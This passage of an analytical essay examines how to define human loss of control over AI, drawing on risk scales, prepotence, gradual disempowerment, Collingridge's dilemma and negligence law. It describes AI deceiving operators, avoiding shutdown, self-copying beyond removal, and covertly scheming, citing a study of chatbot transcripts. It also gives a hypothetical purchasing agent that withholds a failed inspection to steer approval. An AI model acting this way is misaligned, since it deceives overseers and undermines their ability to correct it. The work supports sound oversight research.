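A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic so that very different sums fit on one chart, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. Eight scenarios counted as Bounded, including engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure, and the other four ended in human extinction.

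The exercise shows that when researchers describe a loss of control in detail, they often mean an enormously expensive event that humanity would survive, whereas public debate tends to focus on extinction.

The scores are less informative about control because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, which puts all 12 scenarios on one diagonal line. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure, but argue that the two are nearly equivalent for these scenarios. Even so, the chart doesn't distinguish a terrible failure that engineers stop within an hour from a milder one that nobody can stop for years, which is the most important distinction for a definition based on what people can undo.

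Cost also measures harm regardless of its cause, so a hurricane that did $30 billion of damage would score 71 too. Suppose an AI system had copied itself onto thousands of computers and nobody could remove it, but so far it had only used a little electricity. It would score low, although people would plainly have lost control of it. Some writers regard this loss of control as a harm in itself, a view that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Gomez. The dollar method would grade even the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents by what it cost, regardless of how the agents had behaved.

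The lower boundary has a different weakness. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover minor failures, partly because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the threshold. But they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and few people write detailed scenarios about minor failures. If the purchasing agent ignores the pharmacist's cancellations until the evening, the pharmacist has lost control of it in the ordinary sense, even if the hospital loses only a few hundred dollars. Chin and colleagues allow that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another, so they could call this a loss of control without implying that the hospital as a whole had lost control. A government can reasonably ignore such a failure because it has higher priorities, even though control was lost.

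### When nobody could stop it

Critch and Krueger call AI prepotent if its effects would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and would be unstoppable, regardless of what the damage costs. Unstoppable means that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the effects, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. The technology would still be prepotent if people could only alter the nature of its effects.

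The condition about agreement distinguishes being unable to stop a technology from failing to cooperate to stop it. Suppose every government wants to stop a technology but none will act first. If they could stop it by acting together, the technology isn't prepotent, even if a treaty is very unlikely.

A system could be prepotent without surpassing people in every field. Critch and Krueger compare the danger to that of a virus, which is much simpler than its host but can destroy the host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI system might also become prepotent by outdoing the combined efforts of the world's scientists and engineers, or by persuading nations to hand over their resources.

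Their definition of a "prepotent AI deployment event" covers both deploying a prepotent technology and a technology already in use becoming prepotent. In one example, a group runs a powerful AI system for managing machine-learning development, which is not prepotent because it lacks some key ability. A second group then publishes an algorithm, and the first group's system learns about it and uses it to acquire the missing ability. Neither group released a prepotent system, but people are now in much the same position as if one of them had.

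An inspector who approved the first group's system at release could have been right at the time, but the approval no longer held once someone else published an algorithm. Anyone who judges control by what people can still reverse therefore has to keep checking both the system and what other developers are doing for as long as the system is in use.

Critch and Krueger arrange these events in a sequence. When a technology becomes transformative, people might still be able to stop or reverse its effects. Once it is prepotent, they cannot, though they may be able to direct those effects. If it becomes unsurvivable, they can no longer prevent their own extinction. A single release could bring about all three changes at once, or the changes could occur years apart.

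Humanity might die out even though it could have saved itself at every moment until the end, which does not fit this sequence. Critch and Krueger mention this case but do not pursue it. It is awkward for any definition that relies on irreversibility, because people would never have lost the ability to turn back.

Critch and Krueger treat everyday control as one of three abilities that people need when they delegate work to AI. The other two are comprehension, which means understanding how a system works and what it will do, and instruction, which means conveying what it should do. Control matters most when the other two fail, and people exercise it by shutting down, repairing or dismantling the system. Critch and Krueger allow that pulling a plug could count as an unusual kind of instruction, but its purpose is to override all other instructions.

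They group these abilities together partly to avoid arguments that depend on treating AI systems as agents with aims of their own. All three describe what people can do, which also keeps attention on the people accountable for the work they delegate. The grouping suggests a rough way to judge how exposed someone is. If the pharmacist no longer understands the purchasing agent's forecasts, and the agent often misreads instructions, the hospital may still have control because it can switch the agent off, but it has no other way to control the agent if the switch fails.

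### When every system obeys

People might also lose their influence over society even if every AI system does what its user asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI could cause this without any system seeking power.

They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need their participation. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. If AI can do more of this work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies then has less reason to care what its citizens want. These changes can reinforce one another, because rich automated companies can influence laws and public opinion in ways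 that favour more automation.

Competition can drive the process even if nobody wants the result. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2023 account by Critch and Stuart Russell in which institutions automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster. The automated industries could eventually be able to sustain an economy without people.

The hospital could contribute to this in a small way. Its agent might get better terms from suppliers that also use agents, so the hospital stops buying from those that take orders by telephone, and some of them go out of business. The agent has obeyed every instruction, and the pharmacist can still switch it off, but all the hospitals in the region now have fewer ways to buy medicines without an agent.

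*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But AI development needs chip factories, power stations and functioning institutions, so its progress might slow if AI weakened these. This objection is stronger against scenarios in which society breaks down than against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since an economy that no longer needs people might keep its factories and power stations running well.

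Gradual disempowerment is hard to judge by asking what people can still undo. For a long time, people could reverse it if everyone agreed to, so the technology would not yet be prepotent. But a single company that stopped automating would lose business, and a single voter could do almost nothing. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their grades because it is uncertain.

The Soviet Union raises the opposite problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that its citizens lost control of a political system that people like them had created. They gradually gave up property and free speech to the party, whose leaders came to maintain the system mainly for its own sake. But the Soviet Union ended in 1991, so if only a permanent loss counts, its citizens never lost control of the system, which is hard to accept. The wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is better because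 it also covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible.

### Acting before it is too late

A definition of control based on irreversibility is easiest to apply after control has been lost, when it is too late to act on the result. Before then, people have to predict whether they could reverse what a system does, and they may be wrong. Critch and Krueger include among the possible routes to disaster a team that fails to recognise that its technology is prepotent or will become so. Stix and colleagues similarly acknowledge that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to identify the moment when people lost control, especially in advance.

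Defenders can reply that the lower levels are meant to give warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose levels from 0 to 5, using a method that intelligence agencies developed to detect approaching threats. Level 1 means that signs of trouble, such as a model deceiving its operators or avoiding shutdown, have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Isolated incidents in real use can raise the level to 2, and a consistent pattern across different uses raises it to 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. Level 5 is the first at which corrective measures no longer work, and the scale is meant to get people to act well before then.

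Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control, but they think some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Casper and Mindermann say the same of AI behaviour that undermines people's control.

Experience in other industries gives this reply some support. Barrett and colleagues, who apply an established method of accident analysis to AI, note that control systems often degrade before they fail. An organisation may grow complacent after a long period without accidents, or its operators may rely on an outdated understanding of the system. Several such weaknesses can build up before an event exposes them all at once. Regular audits can find them sooner, and a lack of audits is also a warning sign.

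A growing number of incidents is harder to interpret. *Signals in the Noise* describes a project that analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI chatbots. It found 698 credible incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users did not give it. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. This is worrying, but people may also have used AI more or become keener to share strange conversations. The figures show that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but not how much closer it has brought anyone to an irreversible loss.

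A low grade is useful as a warning only if events at that level tend to precede worse ones. Nobody has seen an irreversible loss of control to AI, so the link between a deleted database and a global catastrophe rests largely on argument and comparisons with other technologies. These justify watching for small failures, but we can't tell from them how far a given failure is from a large one.

The warning levels can also miss dependence, because they rely on signs of misbehaviour. If the hospital's agent never misbehaves, the hospital could stay at level 0 while its staff forget how to buy medicines.

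For cases like this, the difficulty of recovery would be a better warning. Suppose the hospital keeps 30 days of stock. In its first year with the agent, it could return to buying medicines by hand within 10 days. Two years later, after most of the purchasing staff have left, this would take 25 days, and a year after that, 60. During that last year, recovery would begin to take longer than the stock would last. The agent would not have disobeyed once, but the hospital could have noticed the change by holding a yearly drill in which staff bought medicines without it.

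People can use this to measure how close they are to losing control before anything has gone wrong, but only if they first specify what they would be losing. In the example, the hospital would be trying to recover its ability to keep its wards supplied. If the management cared only about being able to switch the agent off, it would measure how long that takes instead, and might find that nothing had changed in three years.

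## Replacing control with unforeseen consequences

The hospital can hold a yearly drill in buying medicines by hand only because someone realized that its staff might forget how. Nobody can plan a drill for a loss that no one has thought of. One response is to ask what unforeseen consequences deploying the purchasing agent will have, instead of asking whether the agent is under control.

Suppose 40 hospitals use the same AI agent to order drugs. At each one, a pharmacist reads every order and can switch the agent off within a minute. One October, signs of a bad winter lead all 40 agents to double their orders for the same antibiotic on the same morning. The manufacturer runs out, and smaller clinics can't get the drug for weeks. Each agent would have passed a shutdown test, and each responded to its own hospital's reasons. An inspector who checked the agents for control one at a time would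 have found nothing wrong, but would have had a better chance of spotting the problem by asking what might happen if 40 hospitals relied on the same forecast.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, gives a real example from finance. In 2010, interactions between many companies' trading algorithms cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

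The new question has several advantages. We don't have to decide whether a system has goals, or whether it resisted a shutdown or merely failed to carry one out, because the patients are short of medicine either way. We can ask it about anything from a spreadsheet with a faulty formula to the most capable AI agent, so we don't first have to decide which systems are advanced enough to worry about. It also concerns harm, which is what most people care about. A toy robot that ignores its remote control is out of control but hurts no one, whereas Wiener's bottle factory bankrupted its owner by following the owner's instructions exactly.

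Investigators can also study consequences case by case, comparing what people expected of a system with what it did. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that AI safety needs more such work, because theories not checked against real cases tend to misrepresent how engineers and users behave.

### From Merton to machine accidents

In his classic 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton listed several reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. They may lack knowledge, or assume that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider any others, or hold values that require an action whatever its consequences. A public prediction can also prove false because people respond to it, as when a forecast of an antibiotic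 shortage leads manufacturers to produce more.

Merton also noted that people tend to claim afterwards that they intended whatever happened. Anyone studying what a hospital failed to foresee therefore needs a record of what it expected, written before it started using the agent.

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies can control technology, added the problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Now the effects are obvious, but too much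 else depends on cars to change them easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form around a technology who have an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct attempts to control it.

The hospital could face the same dilemma on a small scale. In the agent's first month, management could drop it with one telephone call but would have no reason to. Three years later, management might have a good reason to drop the agent but no purchasing staff to take over its work.

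Collingridge's dilemma is about control as well as foresight. To avoid a harmful effect, people must know about it and be able to change the technology, which is close to Wiener's point that we need both information and a way to intervene. Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he emphasized the ability to intervene. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called such decisions "corrigible", a word that here describes a decision, not a machine's willingness to accept shutdown. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform well when people make errors. A hospital could follow this advice by letting the agent buy for most wards while staff keep buying for the rest.

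Croy objects that people can't choose the most correctable option without making predictions. Correctability costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how common and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because nobody foresaw the pollution or had the means to measure it. Croy concludes that developers should pursue some correctable options, but need not insist that every technology be correctable.

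The objection is sound against anyone who claims to know nothing about the future, but people rarely know so little. Genus and Stirling suggest that experience of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even if they don't yet know how a particular technology will work in practice. The hospital has never used an AI purchasing agent, but its managers may well be able to draw on their experience of outsourcing its laundry.

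Machine learning researchers took up the subject under the name "accidents". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined these as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Its example is an imaginary cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Designers who think of the vase in advance can penalise the robot for breaking it, but they can't list everything else in the building that the robot might damage.

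So Amodei and colleagues considered penalising side effects in general, which turned out to be difficult. If the robot loses points for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, it will also try to prevent changes that other people make. Designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. They could also penalise the robot for gaining influence over its surroundings. But one standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, which captures how precise its control is and not how large the consequences are. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million houses gives its owner very little influence, since the power is either on or off.

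Some later classifications have broken up the category of accidents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks.

### Deployment as an experiment

The fullest philosophical treatment of unforeseen consequences in AI comes from van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, which distinguishes three causes:

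- **Lack of due care.** People could have anticipated an effect with reasonable effort but did not. For example, nobody at the hospital checked whether the agent took expiry dates into account.
- **Ignorance.** Developers and users could not reasonably have foreseen the effect, because the knowledge they needed was out of reach. Perhaps the agent's forecasts fail in a way that no one has ever seen in software of this kind.
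- **Indeterminacy.** The effect depends on events that have not happened and choices that nobody has made. Suppliers may or may not start charging more to hospitals that buy through agents, and the hospital doesn't decide which.

Van de Poel accepts that it can be hard to tell which cause was responsible, even afterwards. The distinction is still useful for comparing technologies, because more care helps only with the first cause.

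According to van de Poel, AI systems are especially prone to the other two because they can contain artificial agents with three properties that only the people in a system used to have. These agents are autonomous, meaning that they can change how they operate without anyone's intervention. They are also interactive, meaning that they affect their surroundings and pick up signals from them. Together, these properties make them adaptive. An agent that learns from its dealings with suppliers, for example, will behave next year in a way that depends partly on what the suppliers do in the meantime. Its future behaviour is therefore less settled and harder to predict than that of a drug refrigerator, which will do much the same next year as it does today. Van de Poel leaves open whether the future of such a system is truly undetermined or only unknown, but points out that if we could predict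 how it would develop, we would not need to build it to learn.

This argument doesn't require very advanced AI. In 2023, van de Poel was more concerned about systems that adapt until they no longer serve the values their designers intended than about a takeover by superintelligent machines, which he thought was not a realistic worry for the foreseeable future.

Van de Poel thinks two common remedies are inadequate. The first is to design systems around human values such as fairness and the prevention of harm. This is necessary, but it only adds care at the start, and an adaptive system develops many of its characteristics later. The second is to give machines their own moral reasoning so that they limit themselves. Van de Poel says that nobody yet knows how to build this and that it might make matters worse. People who try to control their surroundings with more complex and tightly connected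 systems often face more unforeseen consequences.

Van de Poel would instead treat the introduction of AI into society as an experiment. We would accept that we can't predict all its effects, introduce AI in a way that lets us learn about them, and keep the ability to change course. The question is then whether experimenting with a technology is acceptable, rather than whether the technology itself is acceptable.

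For this to work, people must be able to monitor how a system changes, understand why it changed, hold someone accountable and reverse the change. Van de Poel calls these requirements "meta-values" because they govern how a system may evolve, whereas ordinary values govern what it does at any one time. Designers should build them in as constraints that the system cannot lose as it adapts. The hospital's agent might, for example, store a copy of itself every week so that engineers could restore an earlier version. Designers should also leave people room to intervene. Engineers often do the opposite, making products safer by limiting what users can do. Some chainsaws, for example, run only when the user presses two switches, which forces people to keep both hands on the saw. Van de Poel approves of that design but thinks AI systems should usually leave people more freedom, even though some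 will misuse it, because the designers will not have thought of everything.

A hospital that restored last year's version of its agent would not get back the staff who had left since then. Van de Poel is aware of this and asks only that people be able to reverse the system's evolution, since requiring all its consequences to be reversible would be unrealistic. But in Collingridge's dilemma, late changes are so difficult mainly because of those consequences, such as the dependence of other people and institutions on the technology.

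Monitoring has limits too, because people have to decide what to measure. Critch and Russell describe a fictional chatbot that advises people on stress. It does very well in a six-month trial. After its release, it gives the same advice to whole groups of friends, who encourage one another to follow it, and many leave their jobs or drop out of college. The trial could not have revealed this effect because it recruited individuals rather than groups of friends.

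Some failures are also too serious to learn from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends a strategy much like van de Poel's for many risks, in which developers deploy a technology in stages, watch for problems and then add measures that target them, but describes it as insufficient for harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation because they could not safely test it.

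Van de Poel keeps control as a goal. The meta-values are meant to keep the evolution of AI systems under "meaningful human control", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had developed. Van de Poel doesn't expect people to steer every change in a system, but wants them to be able to correct it when a change turns out badly. People who could only monitor the system could record the damage but not respond to it. Van de Poel's work is therefore a reason to ask both what we may have failed to foresee and whether we could respond to it, and gives little support to dropping either question.

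### A 5 per cent chance

Nobody can give an example of an unforeseen effect of a deployment in advance, because giving the example means foreseeing the effect. Beforehand, people can at most look harder for effects and estimate how many they are still missing, perhaps from their record with similar systems. They can identify the unforeseen effects only later, and even then they may disagree.

Suppose that before the hospital's managers deploy the purchasing agent, they record a forecast that it has a 5 per cent chance of causing a critical drug to run out on some ward in its first year. In the seventh month, the agent moves all its insulin orders to a cheaper supplier. A flood closes that supplier's factory, and two wards have no insulin for a day. Was this an unforeseen consequence?

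A definition based on unforeseen consequences has to specify how likely people must have thought an outcome was for it to count as foreseen. If any chance is enough, managers could avoid ever being surprised by listing 500 disasters and giving each a tenth of a per cent. Requiring people to have thought the outcome more likely than not would make nearly every rare disaster unforeseen, including fires in buildings whose owners have bought fire insurance.

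It makes more sense to judge the forecast than the single event. One shortage in one hospital is consistent with a 5 per cent chance. If all 40 hospitals made the same forecast, we would expect about two of them to have a shortage in the first year. Suppose eight do. If the hospitals' risks were independent, the chance of eight or more shortages would be less than one in a thousand, so something was wrong with the forecasts. Perhaps 5 per cent was too low, or perhaps it was about right for each hospital but the agents had all moved to the same supplier, so one flood affected many hospitals at once. In the second case, the managers foresaw the shortage at their own hospital but not that other hospitals would run short at the same time and have no insulin to lend.

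Whether an event was foreseen also depends on how we describe it. The managers foresaw "a critical drug running out", but not two wards running out of insulin because of a flood. We can make any event count as unforeseen by describing it in enough detail, or as foreseen by describing it vaguely enough ("something will go wrong").

Whether a consequence was unforeseen also depends on whose foresight counts. A shortage could surprise the hospital's managers even though a storekeeper had warned them about relying on one factory and the software company had seen the agent drop a reliable supplier at another hospital. The patients had probably never heard of the agent. In the case of the 40 hospitals and the antibiotic, several companies might have built the agents, each with sensible expectations about its own product. Critch and Russell put such harms in a separate class because no single group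 of creators caused them. There is therefore no one group whose expectations we could compare with the result.

Anyone who claims that an effect was unforeseen therefore needs to specify who failed to foresee it, how they would have described it, over what period, and how likely they thought it was. Two people can then check the claim and reach the same answer. Without these details, managers have an incentive to put little effort into prediction, because the less they predict, the more they can later call unforeseeable.

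### What a careful person would have foreseen

"Unintended", "unforeseen" and "unforeseeable" mean different things, though people often treat them as equivalent. An effect is *unintended* if nobody aimed for it, *unforeseen* if some stated group did not predict it, and *unforeseeable* if that group would not have predicted it even with reasonable care. When the hospital deployed its agent, the managers may have foreseen that the purchasing staff would lose their skills, even though they did not intend it. The insulin shortage might have been unforeseen but foreseeable, since a careful manager would have asked what happens when a supplier fails.

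Amodei and colleagues use two of these ideas to describe accidents. Their main definition requires behaviour to be unintended, but they also describe an accident as a system producing "harmful and unexpected" results. The lost skills would count as an accident under the main definition but not under the other description.

Courts have long distinguished unforeseen harm from unforeseeable harm. Under negligence law in England, the United States and many other countries, people are generally liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. Defendants can't escape liability merely because they failed to think of such harm themselves.

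Two rulings about one fire show how this works. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Hot metal from welding work set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners sued and lost in 1961 because, on the evidence in that case, the *Wagon Mound*'s operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of the two damaged ships sued separately with different evidence and won in 1966. The judges in that case found that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and that a reasonable person would not have ignored the risk because it was easy to avoid.

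So judges don't need to decide whether a 5 per cent chance counts as foreseeing something. They can ask whether a reasonable person would have acted on it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula. People are negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

If an insulin shortage would cause $2 million of harm and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the hospital should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to prevent it. By this formula, going without a reserve stock is negligent if the stock costs $30,000, but not if it costs $300,000.

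Courts have also considered how much detail must be foreseeable. In a 1963 House of Lords case, workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. It was enough for liability that anyone could have foreseen a child being burned by a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. By the same reasoning, the hospital can't excuse itself by pointing out that nobody predicted a flood at that particular factory.

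People who deploy a system that they know to be unpredictable can foresee that it may do something harmful, and often what kind of harm, even if they can't foresee how it will happen. This weakens the argument, which developers of adaptive systems might make, that nobody can foresee what such systems will do. Developers and deployers also can't rely on common practice in their industry as a defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugboat owners did not provide them. Courts will face such arguments about AI, since California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns harm that the state considers foreseeable.

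The legal test gives van de Poel's distinction between lack of care and ignorance a firmer basis, but courts use it only to decide who should pay after harm has occurred. A hospital deciding whether to deploy an agent also has to consider harms for which nobody would be to blame.

### Hard cases

Suppose a government decides, after a long and honest debate, to put an AI system permanently in charge of the country's economy. Its experts correctly predict everything that follows, including that in ten years nobody will be able to take the power back. Nothing unforeseen has happened, but people have lost control of their economy by almost any definition. Writers on AI risk take such cases seriously. Critch and Krueger distinguish developers who fail to recognise a danger from those who recognise it and go ahead. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many publications,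 reports that the literature presents the loss of human agency as both intentional and unintentional.

A defender of the new question could reply that a handover is fine if people really understood it and wanted it, but their grandchildren never agreed to it. A better reply is that the case is unrealistic, because nobody could predict everything that would follow from permanently giving up power over an economy. This is true, and a strong practical argument against such a handover. But these surprises would matter so much partly because people could no longer respond to them, so the argument works best for someone who still cares about control.

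Suppose nurses discover that the agent's forecasts of drug use help them plan their shifts, and overtime falls by a tenth. Nobody predicted this benefit, so it is an unforeseen consequence of deployment, but it is hardly a reason for concern. Merton warned in 1936 against assuming that unforeseen effects are undesirable. We could restrict the question to *harmful* unforeseen consequences, but then somebody would have to define harm. Even a pleasant surprise can be informative, because it shows that people's picture of the system was incomplete, and the next surprise may be less pleasant. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, recommends that organisations examine themselves critically after near misses as well as safety violations.

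The opposite problem arises when people predict a danger for years and do nothing. Imagine that the pharmacist has written to the management every spring to warn that the purchasing staff are forgetting how to do their jobs. When the agent finally fails, this harm is the most foreseen of all and the least excusable. Critch and Russell classify such cases as "willful indifference" and illustrate them with a fictional company whose software makes money by getting its users to create problems for one another. Some employees object, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. To include these cases, we would have to ask about dangers that nobody has dealt with, whether or not anyone has foreseen them.

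Finally, a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was a test vehicle, and the company was using its test drives to collect data for cars it might sell later. Amodei and colleagues' list of problems includes harm that a system may cause while it is still learning. Their cleaning robot might try out a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket. It would be simpler to ask about the consequences of running a system, whether or not it has been deployed. Counting a car on a public road as already deployed, because it can affect people outside the company, would cover the Uber car but not a robot that injures an engineer in a laboratory.

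The Uber crash also shows that calling a failure "unforeseen" may explain little. Raji and Dobbe point out that test cars are expected to fail, which is why a human operator sits inside. The operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but they rarely did, and US crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber may not have foreseen that particular crash, but it had foreseen the kind of failure that caused it and then neglected the safeguard it had arranged.

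### Does "accident" hide the causes?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to the word "accident" for much the same reason. Krueger writes that the word makes a disaster sound unpredictable, when it may come from an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough, and so it excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger also objects to "misuse", because it suggests that someone set out to do harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from ordinary people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and from competition that rewards them for doing so. Krueger calls this kind of risk "structural" and compares it to climate change.

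Many readers replied that "accident" has no such implication. John Wentworth associated the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes noted that a US presidential commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. Someone who drives with their eyes closed on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident and is obviously at fault. However, Olivier Coutu reported that people who work in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame for a crash.

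Rohin Shah argued that "structural" may be a more forgiving term than "accident". People describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas calling a problem structural suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them toward less caution.

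Byrnes and Rob Bensinger also defended the distinction between "accident" and "misuse". Newcomers often assume that anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe has a malicious user in mind, so it helps to have a name for disasters that the people who switched the system on did not want. Krueger replied that the distinction is less clear than it looks, because in a war between two countries that both use AI, the systems might wipe out humanity in the crossfire without either side's designers intending it. Byrnes thought that the designers' intentions usually do separate the cases that matter, but agreed that the two words don't cover every risk. Krueger's main objection was to the habit of sorting every risk into one or the other, more than to either word.

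The defence of "accident" seems right about ordinary English, in which the word usually means that nobody intended the result. But it doesn't help people who want to ask about *unforeseen* consequences, because "unforeseen" does imply that nobody saw the harm coming. A company that describes a disaster as an unforeseen consequence of deploying its product has already begun to excuse itself. Krueger's objection therefore applies more strongly to "unforeseen" than to "accident".

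The objection about structure is harder to answer by choosing a better word. When the 40 agents all ordered the same antibiotic, each hospital might have taken reasonable care and forecast its own wards' needs sensibly. A hospital that noticed the danger and held back would only have left its own patients without the drug. Critch and Russell point out that there may be no single company responsible for preventing a harm like this, or even able to notice it, and they want regulators to watch how algorithms interact across many companies. A health regulator that could see every hospital's orders might have noticed the rush within hours. It would then have needed some way to ration the antibiotic or pause the orders before the manufacturer ran out.

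## Can control be defined without saying what people want?

A regulator rationing the antibiotic would have to decide which patients needed it most, and people would disagree about that. Control is appealing partly because it seems to let designers avoid such disagreements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls corrigibility an "amoral" safety target for this reason. The system only has to stay open to correction, so nobody has to write down all of human morality first. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms went further, proposing to train AI to defer to human control as its only objective, with no moral values added.

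Critics think this only postpones the problem. A system that obeys every command can still control its users by influencing what they command, so a definition of control has to rule out improper influence. But distinguishing improper influence from honest advice requires some standard of what the user would accept or want.

### True facts, carefully chosen

Suppose the software company trained the hospital's purchasing agent partly by rewarding it for orders that nobody cancelled. The agent has about 200 facts on file for each order and shows the pharmacist five. For an order of anaesthetic from a new supplier, it reports that the price is 12 per cent below last year's, the supplier holds a licence, its last 20 deliveries arrived on time, two nearby hospitals buy from it, and the wards have nine days' stock left. All five are true, but the agent leaves out that the supplier's only factory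 failed an inspection last month. The pharmacist approves the order.

If the pharmacist had pressed cancel, the agent would have stopped at once. It would pass any test of obedience, including one where we imagine someone pressing the button. But the agent largely decides which orders go through, because it decides what the pharmacist knows about them.

Stuart Armstrong's 2018 post *The limits of corrigibility* describes a human version of this. An ageing billionaire dividing his estate among his grandnephews asks his valet for the family photo albums. He has no time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting flattering pictures on top. An honest valet might instead bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire cares about and choose relevant photos.

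A representative selection would not help the pharmacist much. If the agent picked five of its 200 facts at random, the failed inspection would appear in only 2.5 per cent of reports. The agent has to choose facts by relevance, which depends on what the pharmacist cares about.

Asking the pharmacist would often work, but Armstrong gives cases where it isn't enough. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It is unclear whether a valet who wants to keep him in control should coax him. Later the billionaire decides to leave his money to charity, but he has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, so almost anything the valet teaches him will shape what he comes to value.

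Armstrong accepts that designers could list some forbidden techniques, like threats and slanted information. But the list would be useless against an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. We would have to compare what the person ended up wanting with what they should have ended up wanting, which means solving most of the problem of human values. Armstrong thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are still useful along the way.

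### Advice or manipulation?

The usual definitions of manipulation already contain a standard of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by misrepresenting information. The pharmacist reasoned well from the five facts, but those facts may still have misrepresented the order, depending on how much the missing one mattered.

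Steven Byrnes doubts that any principled line separates counsel from manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that we call an influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. We also picture a free choice as one with no cause outside the person who makes it. But people's deepest desires have outside causes, and an AI that models a person well enough can predict how they will respond to anything it might say. The better its predictions, the less sense it makes to ask which of its remarks leave the decision to the person.

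John Wentworth suggested a reason to expect a natural line. A general intelligence probably solves problems by handing parts of them to subprocesses. If those subprocesses kept overwriting one another's goals, the whole would not be very intelligent, so something must stop them from manipulating each other. Wentworth admitted that this doesn't show what the line would look like. Byrnes replied that human thought isn't divided into such modules, and that people keep their larger goal in the back of their minds while working on a smaller one.

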